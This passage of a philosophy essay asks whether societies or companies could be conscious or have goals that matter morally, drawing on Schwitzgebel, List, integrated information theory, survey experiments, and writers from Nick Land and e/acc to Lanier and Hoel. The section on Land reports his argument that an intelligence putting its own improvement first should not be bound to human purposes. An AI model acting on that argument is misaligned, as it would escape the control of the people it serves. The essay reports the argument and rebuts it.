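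His conclusion also depends on the claims that a society can't feel and that its members can't lose their own consciousness to it. Later writers have questioned both.

### Could a country be conscious?

Schwitzgebel (2015) argues in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* that most materialists should accept that a group such as a society could be conscious. Materialism is the view that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, not because they have immaterial souls. His reason is that most materialists already think that rabbits are conscious, and that intelligent aliens could be even if their bodies were very different from ours.

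Schwitzgebel imagines two alien species. The supersquids have brains spread over a thousand tentacles, which can detach and swim away while still exchanging signals at the speed of light. The antheads look like woolly mammoths and converse very well, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads love Shakespeare's plays, though none of the insects inside them knows who he was. If both species are conscious, a conscious being can have parts that are physically separate from each other, or parts that are themselves animals. Less intelligent versions of either species should be about as conscious as rabbits.

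He then compares the United States with a human brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. The country has about 300 million people, and a human eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells, which multiply to 30,000 trillion. If one part in 300 of what those cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is about 100 trillion, as in the brain.

The fraction is a guess, and Schwitzgebel defines information from other people generously, including even the sight of a wall that somebody painted. The figure measures only how much information people exchange, not what they do with it. Schwitzgebel agrees that a huge download wouldn't be conscious, but says the United States uses its information to watch for asteroids, count its population, state its position on Iran and march its army around a mountain. He thinks this is at least as intelligent as what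 a hamster does.

Philosophers have suggested several ways to avoid his conclusion:

| Suggested rule | Why it would exclude the United States | Schwitzgebel's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain (Hilary Putnam) | Its citizens feel pain | If tiny conscious beings took over the work of your neurons, you would stop feeling pain while behaving exactly as before |
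| Consciousness needs fast, synchronised signals (based on Andy Clark's work) | People exchange information too slowly | The rule would also exclude an intelligent alien whose brain worked slowly |
| A conscious thing's representations can't depend on other minds (Fred Dretske) | Its policies have meaning only because people give it to them | Those people are parts of the country, not outside users |
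| We should call a thing conscious only if this is helpful (Daniel Dennett) | It is too unlike a person | We can do so without assuming that its anger feels like ours |
| Consciousness needs neurons, or something like them (Ned Block and John Searle) | Its neurons are in separate heads | Nobody has said which special feature of neurons the country lacks |
| Consciousness needs language | A country isn't a speaker | It makes threats and describes itself, and the rule would exclude dogs and babies |
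| A conscious thing's abilities must come mainly from how its parts interact (David Chalmers, who doesn't endorse the rule) | People do most of the thinking in their own heads | Much of a brain's work also happens inside its subsystems |

Chalmers's suggestion is the most promising. No insect in an anthead understands Shakespeare, but the diplomat who drafts a statement on Iran understands the statement very well. Schwitzgebel is right that brains leave a lot of work to specialised parts, such as those that let a rabbit spot a snake. But those parts don't understand what the rabbit is doing. Many officials do understand what their country is doing, so the country's apparent intelligence may mostly be theirs.

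Another proposal, from François Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), would rule out a group mind if the group's conscious members are related to the whole in a particular way. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this may not exclude existing groups. He also objects that it makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads and looks like a rule invented to avoid an unwelcome result.

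Schwitzgebel doesn't firmly believe that the United States is conscious. His announcement of a draft of the argument, *New Paper in Draft* (2012), left open whether readers should accept the conclusion, reject materialism or become more sceptical of this kind of philosophy. When asked whether conscious groups would have rights, he said in a published answer that he didn't know.

Even if the United States is conscious, the moral consequences might be small. If it felt about as much as a rabbit does, it would deserve about as much concern as one rabbit, in addition to the concern owed to its more than 300 million people. We also wouldn't know what it liked. Growth might please it, hurt it or make no difference to it, so we couldn't conclude that we should help it grow just because it was conscious.

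### Awareness without experience

List (2018), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, argues that group agents have little or no consciousness, although he thinks they really have aims. He distinguishes awareness, which means having information and being able to use it, from experience, which is what pain or the smell of mothballs feels like. A police force can be aware of a suspect, and a university can be asleep in the sense that its offices close for the holidays and it responds only to emergencies, but neither example shows that the group feels anything.

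List looks for a rule for deciding which systems have experiences. If every system that processes information had them, thermostats would too. Limiting experiences to living brains would exclude groups, but we would still need to know what is special about brains. He tentatively settles on neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, according to which a system is more conscious the more its parts depend on one another.

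To measure this, we divide the system in two, set one side at random and see how uncertain the other side's next state becomes. We then do the same in the other direction and add the results. We repeat this for every possible division and, after adjusting for the size of the parts, find the one where the two sides depend on each other least. The total for that division is the system's score, called Φ (phi).

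Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we set one at random, the other's next position is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty. The same is true in the other direction, so the pair scores 2. A system made of two separate pairs like this scores 0, because if we divide it between the pairs, setting one pair at random has no effect on the other.

List thinks a company is closer to the two separate pairs. Its departments mostly depend on their own staff, and its employees do most of the thinking in their own heads. Even if we replaced some board members with a random process, the others could keep much of the board's work going. He concludes that a company would score far below a mouse.

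His point about the board may not hold for every decision. If one of the charity's three directors votes yes and another votes no, the third director's vote decides the matter, even if it is random. But the theory measures everything that happens in the directors' brains, and one vote changes very little of that. So companies plausibly score low, although nobody has calculated a score.

The bigger weakness is the theory itself, which more than 100 researchers called pseudoscience in a 2023 letter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that does only mechanical arithmetic and yet gets a very high score. List replies that his argument requires only that a high score be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. This answers Aaronson, but if the theory is wrong altogether, a company's low score is not evidence about whether it feels.

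List's argument also applies only to groups as they are now. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that a group could in principle be integrated enough to be conscious. According to Schwitzgebel (2019), in *Flavors of Group Consciousness*, even List's co-author Pettit accepts some mild kind of group consciousness.

### What people say about companies

In a study published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people without philosophical training how natural various sentences about a firm called Acme Corporation sounded. People readily accepted sentences saying that Acme intended to release a new product or wanted to change its image. As Knobe reports in Scientific American, they rejected sentences saying that Acme was experiencing great joy or getting depressed. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are willing to attribute intentions to companies, but not feelings.

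One sentence about feelings, that Acme was experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, did better than expected. In a retest with new participants, it averaged 2.9 on a seven-point scale, while a version with "feeling" instead of "experiencing" averaged 3.9. If the word "feeling" put people off, we would expect the second version to score lower.

Sytsma and Machery object that companies differ from people in how they are organised and what they do, so participants may have been responding to those differences. They also found no significant difference in how people rated "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed". Some of Knobe and Prinz's sentences were also poorly matched, and later experiments with better-matched sentences did not find the gap. Another study found that people in Hong Kong distinguished less sharply between groups and individuals than Americans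 did.

The original result is therefore weaker than it first seemed, and it is evidence only about how people talk, but it fits a wider pattern. Knobe reports that people attributed the same kinds of mental states to Google as to God, who they thought could plan but was less able to feel pain or fear. In a 2007 survey by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, people who thought something could feel were more likely to think it wrong to harm it, and those who thought it could plan were more likely to hold it responsible for what it did.

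List and Pettit treat companies in much the same way. They would hold an oil company responsible for a spill but give it only rights that help protect people, such as the right to make contracts. List is more doubtful about a right to free speech, which the US Supreme Court extended to corporate political spending in *Citizens United* (2010). But the court also appealed to the rights of citizens who form associations and of voters who want to hear from them. One can therefore defend or attack the decision by its effects on people, without assuming that a company has interests of its own.

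### Goals without feelings

Some philosophers think goals can matter morally without feelings. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that every living thing has a good of its own, because it grows and maintains itself. A tree can flourish or wither whether or not it feels anything. Taylor was writing about individual organisms, but someone who took Heylighen's comparison literally could try to extend the argument to society. Shelly Kagan suggested in *How to Count Animals* (2019) that a robot with plans and preferences might matter even if it felt nothing. If so, a company with represented aims might matter too.

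The closure of the Bureau of Mines harmed the people who lost their jobs. Suppose instead that they had all found better jobs, other agencies had done the bureau's work equally well, and nobody had missed it. If the bureau's own goals mattered morally, its closure would still have been bad in some way. It is hard to say in what way, or who would have a reason to mind.

One commenter in an online forum took a similar view of society. Even if society had goals that didn't benefit its members, the commenter saw no reason to care about those goals, any more than about the goals of evolution or of one's own genes. People already disregard such goals when they use contraception, which reduces the number of copies their genes leave.

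The commenter went too far by dismissing the goals of everyone except "me or the people I care about", since that includes dismissing the goals of strangers, who can suffer. A better version of the reply is that a goal gives others a reason to care only if someone is better off when it succeeds. The other participant answered that many people find fulfilment in serving something larger than themselves. This is a good reason to value that larger thing, but only because it helps the people who serve it.

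### Growth for its own sake

Nick Land, an English philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, thinks human welfare is the wrong standard. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), he described the history of capitalism as an invasion by a future artificial intelligence that builds itself out of human resources. In his account, profits pay for better machines, which bring in more profits, and people help this process along whether or not they intend to. In "Meltdown" (1994), he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", but he didn't mean this as a warning.

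Land later argued for valuing the process itself. Many AI researchers think that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal, even making paper clips. Land replies that more intelligence helps with any goal, so a system that puts its own improvement first will outdo one that keeps to a fixed purpose. He adds that every ultimate value in nature began as a means to something else. Animals came to want food and sex, for example, because those wants helped them reproduce. He therefore sees nothing strange in intelligence becoming an end in itself, and thinks attempts to make it serve human purposes hold it back.

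This may explain how a system could come to value its own growth, but not why anyone else should value it. A miser may begin by wanting money for what it can buy and end by wanting it for itself, but that gives his neighbours no new reason to make him richer. Land's feedback between profits and machines is also self-reinforcing growth, which needs no target. He relies on the goals of capital, or on a tendency that he treats as a goal, and not on feelings.

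"Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began online in 2022 as a more cheerful version of these ideas. Its best-known writer, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, used the name Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in 2023. He and his co-writers drew on the physicist Jeremy England's argument that matter driven by a steady source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and release more of it. They concluded that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more energy, and that people should help this happen instead of resisting it. They said they had no special loyalty to biological life.

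Even if physics favours systems that use more energy, it doesn't follow that using more energy is good. A forest fire releases energy much faster than the forest did, but nobody has a duty to start one. The e/acc writers also seem to want more than growth. They claimed that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones, but if growth were enough by itself, it wouldn't matter which kind won. They gave little evidence for the claim, and Bostrom's uninhabited society is a hypothetical case where the opposite happens.

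The investor Marc Andreessen instead justifies growth by its usefulness to people. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) names Land and Beff Jezos among its patron saints and celebrates what it calls the techno-capital machine, but it also says that this machine works for people. On that view, growth is good only as long as people benefit from it. Evidence that they had stopped benefiting would therefore be a reason to slow it down, though Land wouldn't see it as one.

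### Keeping persons in view

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, thinks talk of a collective mind belittles the people who do the work. In "Digital Maoism" (2006), he complained that his Wikipedia entry kept calling him a film director, although he had made only one short experimental film. The entry had no single author he could argue with, and he thought readers were starting to treat such text as if it came from an all-knowing source. He accepted that crowds do some things well, such as setting a price, but thought individuals still had to choose the questions and check the answers.

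Lanier argued in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that when a computer seems as intelligent as a person, the computer may have improved, or people may have lowered their idea of what a person is. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he pointed out that translation software learns from the work of human translators, who usually get neither credit nor payment. If we say that the network translated a letter, we may forget that we owe the translators anything.

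Lanier's argument shows that the way we describe a system can affect who gets the money. It doesn't rule out a collective mind, since a system could have goals and still depend on underpaid translators. Lanier relies on the interests of people, who can feel, and values networks for what they do for people.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues more broadly, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, that being human has a value of its own, beyond happiness. Drugs keep the people in *Brave New World* happy, but the novel describes a dystopia because they lack human relationships. Hoel proposes judging a future civilisation by a "Shakespeare test" of whether it could still appreciate Shakespeare and see itself in his plays. People who lived on other planets or never grew old might pass, but a planet-wide mind would not, because jealousy, marriage and murder would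 mean nothing to it.

Hoel admits that what counts as human is subjective. He also says that we can't make moral judgements about inhuman futures, yet he makes one by calling them horrors. One reader replied that humanity's short-sightedness is wiping out other species, so people might do better if they became less human. Hoel's test helps people notice what they would lose, but it doesn't show that every change that fails it would be bad.

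His argument is stronger when he relies on the capacity to feel. He thinks that AI systems could be extremely intelligent without being conscious, and that people would owe such systems nothing. He thinks uploads might also lack consciousness. Someone who wants persons to continue could therefore share Chalmers's hopes and still oppose uploading, if they thought the upload would feel nothing.

Hoel also doubts Spencer's claim that the members of a society can't lose their own consciousness. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient sometimes behaves as if they had two streams of consciousness. Hoel infers that joining two people's brains closely enough might turn two streams into one. A society linked this way could become a single mind, which Hoel compares to the murder of billions.

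No existing network comes close to this, since people who exchange messages keep their own experiences. But the possibility matters morally because, under Tononi's theory, when one system is part of another, only the more integrated one is conscious. Schwitzgebel thinks this is absurd, because one more postal vote in a sufficiently complicated election could then make all the voters unconscious. If Tononi is right, though, a collective could have feelings of its own only once its members had lost theirs. Anyone objecting on the members' behalf would therefore have to do so before the merger, while the members were still conscious.
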